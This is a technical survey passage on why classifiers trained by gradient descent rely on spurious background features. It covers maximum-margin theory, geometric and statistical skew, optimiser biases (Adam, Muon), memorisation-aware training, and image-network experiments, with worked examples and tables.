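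Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest test loss, on data with the same correlations as the training set, lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. Anyone who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data will therefore select a model that uses the background. Bombari and Mondelli also extend the analysis to random-feature models, which behave like ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the number of features.

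In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible result for ridge regression on data from several groups. They find that differences in test error between groups can persist no matter how many parameters the model has.

### Using held-out predictions against memorisation

If memorising the minority removes the need to learn shape, a training method could try to restore that need. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) first isolates the effect of memorisation by running a simulation like that of Puli and colleagues with and without the noise features. The spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature.

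Without the noise features, the classifier learned the spurious feature first. The minority examples it got wrong then pushed the boundary towards the core feature, until the classifier was correct on new examples from both groups. With the noise features, the classifier again learned the spurious feature first, but it then used the noise features to fit the minority examples, so the training loss reached zero without the boundary moving towards the core feature.

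Bayat and colleagues prove that if the noise vanishes, the classifier converges to one that uses only the core feature and makes no errors on new examples. They also prove that if there is enough noise and the spurious feature is large enough, the classifier predicts the label associated with the background for every new example, and so misclassifies the whole minority.

The printed conditions are too weak for the result to hold. Noise in the core feature has to be negligible, because Gaussian noise of fixed size would make perfect accuracy on new examples impossible. The second case requires only that the number of noise features be much larger than log n. That number also has to grow with the size of the minority, because the classifier can't memorise the minority with far fewer noise features than minority examples.

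Their remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), relies on memorised examples being easy to fit but hard to predict when left out of training. MAT uses an existing method, XRM, to train two networks on random halves of the data in a way that favours learning the spurious feature. Each network then predicts labels for the half it was not trained on. MAT converts these held-out predictions into a probability for each label, using the networks' overall pattern of mistakes. While training the final network, it adds the logarithm of that probability to the network's score for each label.

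Suppose the held-out probability of "cow" is 0.9 for a cow on grass and 0.1 for a cow on sand. For the cow on grass, the added terms favour the right answer by log 9, or about 2.2. For the cow on sand, they favour "camel" by the same amount, and the network has to overcome this using the photograph. The added terms already contain the evidence from the background, so the network gains little by learning the background again and more by learning shape.

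Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and in CivilComments it is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives worst-group accuracy when no group labels are available for training or for choosing the final model. The last column gives results for a network trained with GroupDRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, using the groups that XRM infers.

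| Dataset | Ordinary training | MAT | XRM with GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.2% |

MAT's gains over ordinary training are large on the photographs and modest on the text. Compared with XRM combined with GroupDRO, MAT does equally well on Waterbirds, slightly better on two datasets and four points worse on CivilComments. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions, which both methods use, and less from how MAT uses them.

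To check whether MAT reduces memorisation, Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence on Waterbirds. A training example's self-influence is the change in the model's confidence on that example when it is removed from the training set. After ordinary training, minority photographs had higher self-influence than majority ones. After MAT, the groups had similar scores, and the scores were lower overall. One would expect this if the ordinary network had memorised the minority and the MAT network had learned something that carries over between photographs. The scores are approximations because exact values would require retraining the network once for every photograph.

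Memorisation can be harmless. In a small regression example, Bayat and colleagues gave the inputs very weak noise features and added random errors to the targets. The model learned the true function and used the noise features only to fit the errors, so its predictions for new inputs were accurate. When they made the noise features ten times as large, the model relied on them and learned the true function only partly.

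## What gradient descent does before it reaches the maximum margin

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, but training always stops after a finite time. On the four-point data, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, but a classifier trained for any finite time still uses it. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to statistical skew, which means that the majority outnumbers the minority. Geometric skew depends instead on where the photographs lie.

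### The four-point data over time

This example uses the four points with B = 1, and p is the majority's share of the training set. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves like the logistic loss when the margins are large and has an exact solution here. They let the step size shrink towards zero, so the weights change continuously with time t, an idealisation called gradient flow. For ordinary gradient descent with a small step size, t is roughly the step size times the number of steps.

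The weights start at zero and there is no intercept. Write u = w_inv + w_sp for the majority's margin and v = w_inv − w_sp for the minority's. The loss is p · e^(−u) + (1 − p) · e^(−v), and following its gradient gives

du/dt = 2p · e^(−u)

dv/dt = 2(1 − p) · e^(−v).

Each margin changes independently of the other. The first equation means that e^u grows at the constant rate 2p, and the second that e^v grows at the constant rate 2(1 − p). Both start at 1, so

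w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The weights grow without limit, so the ratio w_sp/w_inv is a better measure of the boundary's tilt than w_sp alone.

| Time t | w_inv, p = 0.9 | w_sp, p = 0.9 | Ratio, p = 0.9 | Ratio, p = 0.6 | Ratio, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
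| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

For p = 0.9, the original cow-and-camel mix, the boundary is 15 degrees from vertical at t = 100 and still 5 degrees away at t = 1,000,000. With the step size of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used in their simulation, reaching t = 1,000,000 would take a billion steps. The ratio would not fall to 0.01 until t reached about 10⁴⁸.

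At the start, every photograph has the same loss, so the gradient simply averages the labels times the features. That average is (1, 2p − 1), or (1, 0.8) for p = 0.9. The 90 majority photographs push w_sp up and the 10 minority photographs push it down. As w_sp grows, the minority's losses become larger than the majority's, and each minority photograph pulls harder. The two pulls balance at

w_sp = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)),

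which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. A classifier that could see only the background would learn the same weight.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that gradient descent learns the spurious correlation in its early steps, and that later gradients are too small to remove it quickly. In the exact solution, w_sp never decreases. The ratio w_sp/w_inv shrinks only because w_inv keeps growing, and w_inv grows like ln t because the gradients shrink as the margins increase.

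The delay comes from the shrinking steps. Rescaling every gradient to the same length keeps the weights on the same path but makes their norm grow in proportion to the number of steps. With steps of length 0.1, the ratio would reach 0.01 after about 1,100 steps.

Training accuracy does not reveal the tilt, because both margins are positive as soon as training begins. The classifier also labels the reversed test set correctly if the photographs in it lie at the same four points. It makes errors when the animal is harder to recognise or the background is stronger. At t = 100, it misclassifies a cow on sand if the cow's shape value is below 0.26, or if the shape value is 1 but the sand is more than 3.8 times as strong as in training.

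A larger background feature causes errors sooner. At B = 2, the average product of label and features is (1, 1.6), so the minority has a negative margin after the first step.

### When longer training helps and when it hurts

Both skews can occur in the same dataset. In the two-distance example, with distances of 1 and 4 and B = 2, the maximum-margin classifier has a ratio w_sp/w_inv of 0.75. If there are nine majority photographs for each minority one, the first gradient step points along (1.3, 1.6), a ratio of 1.23, so the classifier initially relies on the background more than the maximum-margin classifier does.

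If the groups are equal in size, the first step points along (2.5, 0) instead. The classifier ignores the background at first and starts to use it as training continues. Longer training therefore reduces the effect of unequal counts but increases the effect of unequal distances. Whether stopping early protects the minority depends on which skew is stronger.

### The general theorem

Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem applies to any easy-to-learn task, with any number of shape coordinates. It requires the invariant features to have exactly the same distribution in the training set's majority and minority groups. Under this condition, the skew ratio κ equals 1 and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background.

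Let M be the largest margin that the maximum-margin classifier gives to any training example, and let c = 2(2M − 1)/B². For gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from zero weights, the background's contribution to the score of any training example, relative to the shape's, satisfies

B · w_sp / |w_inv · x_inv| ≥ C₁ · ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M · ln(t + 1))

B · w_sp / |w_inv · x_inv| ≤ C₂ · ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(t + 1)

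at late times, where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t. Both bounds are zero when p is ½, and both increase with p. Earlier work had already shown that convergence to the maximum margin can be as slow as 1/ln t. The theorem adds the dependence on the strength of the correlation.

The proof begins with the rate of change of w_sp. Because the shapes have the same distribution in both groups, this rate splits into two factors. One is the average of e^(−shape margin), which is always positive. The other is

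B · (p · e^(−B · w_sp) − (1 − p) · e^(B · w_sp)),

which is positive until B · w_sp reaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and zero there. So w_sp rises from zero and never passes that value.

Nagarajan and colleagues bound the denominator using the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Late in training, the weights are the maximum-margin weights times ln t, plus a comparatively small remainder. The shape's contribution to each training example's score therefore lies between ½ ln(1 + t) and 2M ln(1 + t). They divide the limit on B · w_sp by the smaller of these to get the upper bound.

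The lower bound comes from integrating the rate of change to show that w_sp reaches some positive value, then dividing that value by 2M ln(1 + t). The integral starts at t = 0, but the estimate of the shape's contribution holds only at late times, so the exact expression involving c is doubtful. The 1/ln t rate still holds because w_sp only rises, so after t = 1 it never falls below its value at that time.

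Nagarajan and colleagues also analyse the four-point data under the logistic loss. Their printed upper bound contains ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever there is a majority. With the fraction the right way up, the bound for late times is

w_sp/w_inv ≤ ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(t/2 + 1).

Even this version fails when p is above about 0.93, because the denominator is slightly too large. For p = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000, the ratio is 0.188, which exceeds the bound of 0.175. The error is a constant added to ln t, so it doesn't affect the rate.

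### Copying the majority

Real datasets usually have both skews, so a model's test errors can't be attributed to one or the other. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by copying examples. They made two versions of each image, one where a spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it contradicted the label. This control set has neither skew. They then copied the images where the feature agreed until this majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one. The copies repeated existing constraints, so the geometry stayed the same.

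The MNIST experiment used 30,000 digits and a second image channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The control set had 60,000 images and the skewed set had 330,000. A three-layer fully connected network was trained on each set.

The CIFAR-10 version has ten classes, so its spurious feature was a pattern of coloured lines with ten forms, one per class. Each of 5,000 photographs appeared once with every form, giving a control set of 50,000 images. Adding 405,000 copies of images whose lines matched their class produced the ten-to-one ratio. The network for this version was a 20-layer ResNet.

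At test time, they varied the strength of the spurious feature and made it agree or disagree with every label. On both tasks, the network trained on the skewed set was less robust to these changes. More training can't explain the difference, because the network trained on the skewed MNIST set takes over five times as many steps in the same number of passes through the data, and the theory predicts that more steps should reduce its reliance on the spurious feature.

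The CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not completely robust either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this has other causes, specific to how neural networks learn representations.

The researchers found the same slow convergence in survey data on eating habits and physical condition, rather than images. They trained a linear classifier to predict obesity, with use of public transport as the spurious feature. Training ran for up to 10,000 passes over the data, far more than the classifier needed to fit it. The weight on public transport, relative to the norm of the weight vector, took a long time to approach its final value near zero, and took longer when the majority group's share was 85% than when it was 75%.

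*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random part of the data. In this model, the true signal is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which no linear rule can compute, while the spurious feature is a single input. The network soon predicts from the spurious input alone, with positive margins on the majority group and negative margins on the minority. The weight on the spurious input then becomes large enough to exponentially suppress the growth of the weights on the signal.

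### Adam and the largest weight

Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so all weights move by similar amounts even if their gradients differ greatly. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that a linear classifier trained with Adam on separable data converges to a different maximum-margin solution, which minimises the max norm (the largest absolute weight) instead of the Euclidean norm ‖w‖.

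In the two-distance example, the weights are (0.4, 0.3) under either norm, because no classifier can satisfy both constraints with w_inv below 0.4.

The norms lead to different results when the minority is farther away, for example at 20 instead of 4, with the majority still at 1. In this example the background has length 2 but may be spread evenly over several coordinates, like a faint tint over many pixels.

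| Norm minimised | Background coordinates | Reliance R | Shape value a new cow on sand needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | any number | 0.80 | more than 4 |
| Max norm | 1 | 0.67 | more than 2 |
| Max norm | 196 | 0.90 | more than 9.5 |

Many small weights have no larger a max norm than one weight of the same size. Under the max norm, the classifier therefore tends to rely less on a concentrated background than it would under the Euclidean norm, and more on a spread-out one.

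In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Ortega (2026) found this reversal in a small neural network trained to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2. The images came with an extra block of inputs whose sign agreed with the label 95% of the time. Ortega spread this shortcut over either 4 or 196 coordinates, keeping its norm fixed, and compared training methods at the same training loss. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding an L2 penalty (a penalty on ‖w‖²) to the loss. The table gives accuracy when the shortcut is reversed.

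| Training method | 4 coordinates | 196 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD with a cap on each weight | 76.4% | 20.8% |

The last row is the best evidence that the norm is responsible, because it uses ordinary SGD steps and changes only the set of allowed weights, yet closely reproduces AdamW's results. But AdamW's disadvantage on 196 coordinates disappeared when the shortcut was twice as strong, and the differences shrank to at most 9 points when the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time or less.

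In earlier experiments, Adam had performed better more generally. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same digits with a coloured patch of two by two pixels in one corner. With the colours swapped at test time, Adam reached 86% accuracy and SGD reached 66.6%. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

One explanation is that SGD learns simple rules, while Adam learns several features at once. In a two-layer network trained on synthetic data, gradient flow provably learns a linear boundary from one feature. A simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient learns a bent boundary from two features.

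The max norm should help when the patch is small, so the digit result fits Ortega's. But Ortega found no clear difference between Adam and SGD when both used an L2 penalty and reached the same training loss, so Adam's adaptive steps alone don't guarantee an advantage.

The max-norm theorem also has exceptions. Adam adds a small constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, to the quantity it divides by. Late in training, the gradients become much smaller than ε and the steps become proportional to the gradient, so the classifier eventually approaches the Euclidean maximum margin instead.

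Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that if the step size falls like 1/√t, the change in the steps comes after a number of iterations proportional to (ln(1/ε))². Getting appreciably closer to the Euclidean margin than any max-norm solution takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the step size falls like 1/t, that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. So in practice, training may well end while the classifier is still close to the max-norm solution.

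These results assume that each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the Euclidean maximum margin instead. Signum, which uses only the signs of averaged gradients, converges to the max-norm margin for any batch size.

### Muon and the order of learning

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the update into independent directions, as in a singular value decomposition, and gives them all the same size. The corresponding margin uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch an input.

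In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of digits whose colour matched their class 99% of the time. All the optimisers they compared classified the majority group almost perfectly, but Muon was more accurate on the minority group, especially early in training. Colour accounted for the strongest components of these images, while the digits' shapes accounted for weaker ones.

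In a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent learns each component at a rate proportional to its variance, so a component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long to learn. A simplified version of Muon learns all components at the same rate until each reaches its final value. Both methods end at the same solution, so Muon's advantage in this model depends entirely on what the classifier has learned when training stops.

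Learning all features at once is a disadvantage if the spurious feature is the weaker one. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to every training digit, at a position that identified its class, and tested on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam because it learned the digits' shapes before the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, SGD started to learn it first, and Muon's peak accuracy overtook SGD's.

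## Data for which the bounds give no protection

The bounds on reliance hold for easy-to-learn tasks, meaning tasks that satisfy five assumptions. Nagarajan and colleagues constructed a small example of failure for each assumption, meant to violate only that assumption. In some, the skew ratio κ doesn't exist or no longer limits the reliance R. In others, the bounds still hold, but a small R doesn't make the classifier accurate, or more data doesn't make R small.

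### Noisy shapes

Suppose shape is only a partial guide to the label. In training, x_inv is Gaussian with mean y and variance σ²_inv, and x_sp is Gaussian with mean y and variance σ²_sp. For either feature, the logarithm of the ratio between its density for cows and its density for camels is

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²]/(2σ²) = 2x/σ².

If the classes are equally common and the features are independent given the label, these logarithms add up. The most accurate rule on the training distribution therefore predicts "cow" when

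x_inv/σ²_inv + x_sp/σ²_sp > 0.

Each feature's weight is 1 divided by its variance. Nagarajan and colleagues write 1 divided by the standard deviation, which gives the same rule only if the two variances are equal. The correct weights agree with *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), which derives a weight of 2μ/σ² for Gaussian features with mean μ · y.

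If shape has a standard deviation of 1 and background has a standard deviation of 2, a rule that uses shape alone has an error of 15.9%. The best rule gives the background a quarter of the weight of shape, which lowers the error to 13.2% in training but raises it to 25.1% when the background's relation to the label is reversed.

No invariant-only classifier separates a large sample of such data, so κ is undefined. Collecting more photographs doesn't help, because the rule is already the best one for unlimited data. Knowing which domain each photograph came from helps only sometimes. Invariant risk minimisation uses this information to look for features whose best classifier is the same in every training domain. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, it finds the invariant rule if there are more domains than spurious features, and otherwise relies on them.

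Noise of this kind may be uncommon in labelled photographs. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) that people usually label an image by looking at the object, so the object contains all the information about the label. The exception is when the object is so blurred that the person labelling it uses the background instead.

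### Shapes that move towards the boundary

In the next example, the shapes change between training and test. The true boundary is at x_inv = −0.5, but every training animal has x_inv = 2y or 3y. If both distances occur on both backgrounds, κ is 1 and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. Its boundary is at 0, halfway between the nearest cows and camels.

At test time, the animals are at −0.5 + 0.1y, so cows are at −0.4 and camels at −0.6. The classifier labels all of them camels, so it misclassifies every cow even though the bounds are correct here and R is zero.

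Every threshold between −2 and 2 fits the training data equally well, so no other method could reliably find the right one. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error if a gap separates the two classes' shapes in training and test shapes may fall outside the bounded range seen in training. At least two boundaries fit the training data, and the test animals may lie where those boundaries give different labels.

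They also prove that if every combination of shape and background that can occur at test can also occur in training, a classifier with the lowest possible error on the training distribution has the lowest possible error at test too, even if it uses the background. Because this result is about the whole distribution, it doesn't rule out mistakes that come from training on a finite sample, as in the two-distance example, where cows on sand at distance 1 are missing by chance.

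### Shapes that depend on the background

More data can't remove the skew if cows on sand really look different from cows on grass. Suppose the cow on grass is at (x_inv, x_sp) = (0.25, 0.75), the cow on sand is at (1.75, −0.75), and the camels are at the same points with both signs flipped. Shape alone still determines the label, but x_inv + x_sp is also 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel.

The maximum-margin weights are (1, 1), so the boundary runs diagonally and R is 0.75. A new cow at the same distance as the cow on grass, but standing on sand, scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

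The bounds still hold, but κ is 1/7 for a training set of any size. It is also 1/7 when the groups are equally large and the background is therefore uncorrelated with the label, so subsampling can't reduce R here.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies a more extreme dependence, in which the invariant features completely determine the spurious one, in linear regression with fewer examples than features. In one case, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z = (1, 0), so s is 1 and the target is 2.

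Without s, the smallest-norm fit puts a weight of 2 on z₁, for a squared norm of 4. With s, it puts 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a squared norm of 2. The second model uses s although s adds no information. Because s contains αz₂, the second model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α, while the first gives it zero. The right weight for z₂ is 2, so using s reduces the error if α is between 0 and 4 and increases it if α is outside that range.

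Khani and Liang also prove that removing such a feature can help or hurt even when the data is balanced. For almost any list of targets and spurious values, there are some invariant features for which removing the spurious feature helps and others for which it hurts.

### Many weak spurious features

Each of the many pixels in a photograph's background may be only weakly related to the label. Suppose x_inv = y, as in the four-point data, but the background has D coordinates, each +1 or −1. Each coordinate independently matches the label with probability at least (1 + c)/2, which is 60% when c = 0.2.

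Nagarajan and colleagues show that the background's total weight, relative to the weight on shape, is at least c√D/2 when D is large enough. The proof first separates the training set with the background alone. Give every background coordinate a weight of 1/√D, so that the norm is 1. A photograph's margin is then at least c√D on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms is likely to fall below its average. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it gives all m training photographs a margin of at least

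c√D − √(2 ln(m/δ)).

This is at least c√D/2 if D ≥ 8 ln(m/δ)/c².

Now let M be the largest margin that background weights of norm 1 can give to the whole training set, with no intercept. Shape adds w_inv to every margin, so the background has to supply 1 − w_inv, which takes a norm of (1 − w_inv)/M. The squared norm of all the weights is

w_inv² + (1 − w_inv)²/M².

It is smallest when w_inv = 1/(1 + M²), which makes the background's norm M/(1 + M²). Dividing one by the other gives

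‖w_sp‖/w_inv = M ≥ c√D/2.

The paper's condition on D is much too weak, because its proof underestimates how much the sum varies. For 100 photographs, c = 0.2 and δ = 1%, the published condition requires 11 coordinates, while the corrected one requires 1,843. If 11 coordinates each matched the class 60% of the time, most of them would point to the wrong class in about a quarter of photographs.

With 1,843 coordinates, the norm of the background weights is at least 4.3 times the weight on shape. Shape then supplies at most about 5% of the required margin, so reversing every background coordinate misclassifies all the training photographs, not just the support vectors.

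In the four-point data, a single minority photograph was enough to remove all reliance on the spurious feature. Here a minority photograph would be one whose coordinates mostly contradict its label, and the chance of drawing one is below 1 in 10¹⁵. Every photograph has some coordinates that contradict its label, but the sum of all its coordinates behaves like one spurious feature with no minority group. This assumes the coordinates are independent. Neighbouring pixels usually aren't, so a real background contains fewer independent clues than its pixel count suggests.

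The idea comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In their model, one strong feature matches the label y 95% of the time, while each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on unshifted data has at most 19% accuracy under such shifts. Because their strong feature is imperfect, a highly accurate classifier has to use the weak ones. In the version by Nagarajan and colleagues, shape always predicts the label, and the classifier uses the background only because of the preference for a small norm.

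### Mixed coordinates

The fifth assumption is that shape and background have separate coordinates. It fails if the classifier observes x_inv and the sum x_inv + x_sp. With x_inv = y and x_sp = ±0.5, the cow on grass is at (1, 1.5) and the cow on sand is at (1, 0.5). The camel on sand is at (−1, −1.5) and the camel on grass is at (−1, −0.5).

The weights (1, 0) use only shape and give every photograph a margin of 1. But the second coordinate also has the right sign for every photograph, so weights that use both coordinates can have a smaller norm. The constraint for the cow on sand is w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weights that satisfy it are (1, 0.5)/1.25 = (0.8, 0.4). These weights give the cow on grass a margin of 1.4, which satisfies its constraint too, so they are the solution. Their norm is 0.89, compared with 1 for shape alone.

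In terms of the original features, the score is 1.2 · x_inv + 0.4 · x_sp. The background has a weight of 0.4 whatever its correlation with the label, as long as it contradicts the label in at least one training photograph. Even if most cows stood on sand, the classifier would still treat grass as evidence for a cow. Shape alone needs the same norm for the minority as for the whole set, so κ is 1 and the upper bound would limit R to zero, but R is actually 0.2.

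This mixing changes the distances between photographs, which a rotation does not. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, removes the effect of such changes. Holstege and colleagues show that the maximum-margin problem on whitened data is the same as minimising the average squared margin while keeping every margin at least 1. In the mixed example, weights of 1 on x_inv and 0 on x_sp give every photograph a margin of exactly 1, so the average squared margin is as small as it can be. Whitening therefore completely removes the reliance on the background.

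Whitening does not help in the two-distance example because it corrects a poor choice of coordinates, not unequal distances from the boundary. The weights (0.4, 0.3) already give every photograph a margin of 1, so the solution after whitening is the same and R stays at 0.6.

### Backgrounds stronger than in training

The classifier in the mixed example makes no mistakes when the background is reversed, because its training set included all four combinations of animal and background. It labels a cow a camel only if x_sp falls below −3, which is six times the background strength seen in training. Such errors can also occur when all five assumptions hold, because the assumptions restrict the background to +B and −B in training but not at test time.

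Suppose the background of a majority support vector becomes −k times its training value. Its margin was 1, of which R came from the background, so the new margin is

1 − R − kR = 1 − (1 + k)R.

This is negative once k exceeds 1/R − 1. An ordinary reversal is the case k = 1, which gives the earlier threshold of R = 1/2. The last column of the table shows how large κ must be for the upper bound to guarantee a given R.

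| Reliance R | Support vector fails when k exceeds | κ needed to guarantee this R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 |

Minority support vectors can also be misclassified if their background, which already contradicts the label, becomes stronger. Their limit is higher, at k = 1/R + 1 times the training strength.

A classifier is safe for every k only if its reliance on the spurious feature is exactly zero. Ahuja and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their linear model. If spurious features can take values outside their training range, only a classifier that puts no weight on them achieves the lowest possible error in every domain, and minimising the training error doesn't guarantee finding such a classifier.

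### Data that no boundary separates

If the classes overlap enough, or if one label in the four-point data is wrong, no weights give every example a positive margin. The maximum-margin problem then has no solution, so the bounds don't apply. A soft-margin classifier, which allows margin violations but penalizes them, still exists, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Noisy data may still be separable if there are enough features. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that for Gaussian features, the number of features per example has a sharp threshold above which logistic regression has no finite optimum. This means some boundary separates the data, at least weakly.

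Gradient descent on the logistic loss has a well-defined limit in either case. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) describes this limit by dividing the training set into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some weights give it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. The remaining examples contradict one another, and in the directions they span, the weights converge to a unique finite optimum. In the perpendicular directions, the weights grow like ln t and converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier of the separable part.

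One wrong label can therefore change the limit completely. Suppose the four-point data has B = 1, with 90 majority and 10 minority photographs, and the model has no intercept and starts with zero weights. The majority's margin is w_inv + w_sp and the minority's is w_inv − w_sp. If one majority photograph has the wrong label, the loss on that group is smallest when the other 89 have a margin of ln 89, or about 4.49, while the minority's margin keeps growing.

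| Wrong labels | Margin, correctly labelled majority | Margin, correctly labelled minority | w_sp/w_inv at t = 1,000,000 | Limit of w_sp/w_inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 0.08 | 0 |
| One majority photograph | 4.49 | no limit | −0.46 | −1 |
| One minority photograph | no limit | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1 |
| One in each group | 4.49 | 2.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

One wrong label among the 90 in the majority eventually makes grass count as evidence for a camel. In the calculation, w_sp starts positive and becomes negative at about t = 460. A wrong label in the minority instead makes the classifier rely far more on the background than it would with clean labels.

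The two effects cancel if wrong labels are equally frequent in both groups. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, both margins converge to ln 9, or 2.20, and w_sp converges to zero. Convergence is also faster than the 1/ln t rate on clean data, because the weights have a finite optimum. If annotators mislabel cows on sand more often than cows on grass, the background keeps a positive weight.

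When overlapping shapes make the data inseparable, the limit is usually just the finite optimum. For the noisy Gaussian features above, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, this optimum approaches (2, 0.5) as the training set grows, which are the weights of the most accurate rule derived above.

The step size also matters more when the optimum is finite. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, note that on separable data, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction with any fixed step size. On inseparable data, it can settle into a repeating cycle, even when the step is small enough for it to converge from starting points near the optimum. The first known cycles needed a few extremely large data points, but Meng and colleagues found others in which every data point has the same length.

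## Evidence from neural networks

In most image networks, the last layer is a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, its learned features, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If the earlier layers stayed fixed during training, the results for linear classifiers would apply directly, with learned features in place of shape and background. But all the layers train together, so training can change both the features and the photographs' distances from the boundary.

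### Altered photographs

Nagarajan and colleagues provided early evidence by altering ordinary image datasets and training ResNets on them. One experiment added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, using the ten patterns from the copying experiment. In half of the training images, the pattern matched the class. In the other half, it was chosen at random from the other nine. The ResNet's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points or more on test images where the patterns no longer corresponded to the classes.

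They attribute the drop to geometric skew, because a ResNet's weights have to move farther to fit more images. But the minority is large, making up half of the training set. If the norm grew like √n, the skew ratio κ would be 0.71, and the linear theorem would limit the reliance R to 0.41. There is also a statistical skew, since each class appears with its matching pattern about nine times as often as with any other pattern. This experiment can't separate the effects of the two skews, whereas the copying experiment isolated the statistical skew.

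In the next experiment, colour was uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues took 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, blanked the red channel and divided each image's brightness between green and blue. Bluish images had 95% of their brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and greenish images had the reverse. Only about 20 training images, chosen without regard to the animal, were greenish. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image was greenish. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

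The explanation uses the sum and difference of the blue and green channels. The sum is the original photograph, whatever its tint. Blue minus green is 0.9 times the photograph for a bluish image and −0.9 times the photograph for a greenish one. Weights that use the difference to tell cats from dogs are therefore right for most bluish images and tend to be wrong for greenish ones. The difference acts as a spurious feature, and the 20 greenish images are its minority group.

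The same problem can be described more simply as a shortage of greenish examples. A linear classifier's output for a greenish image depends almost entirely on its weights on the green channel. Bluish images have little brightness in that channel, so the roughly 20 greenish photographs have a large influence on those weights, and they are too few for learning the difference between cats and dogs. The experiment doesn't distinguish this shortage from a preference for the spurious feature.

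In a third experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tested mixed coordinates, which carry both shape and background. They added a line to the last colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph, regardless of class, and changed the line's brightness at test time. Accuracy fell by about 27 points or more. As a control, they removed the photograph from that channel and left only the line. Changing the brightness then had no effect on accuracy.

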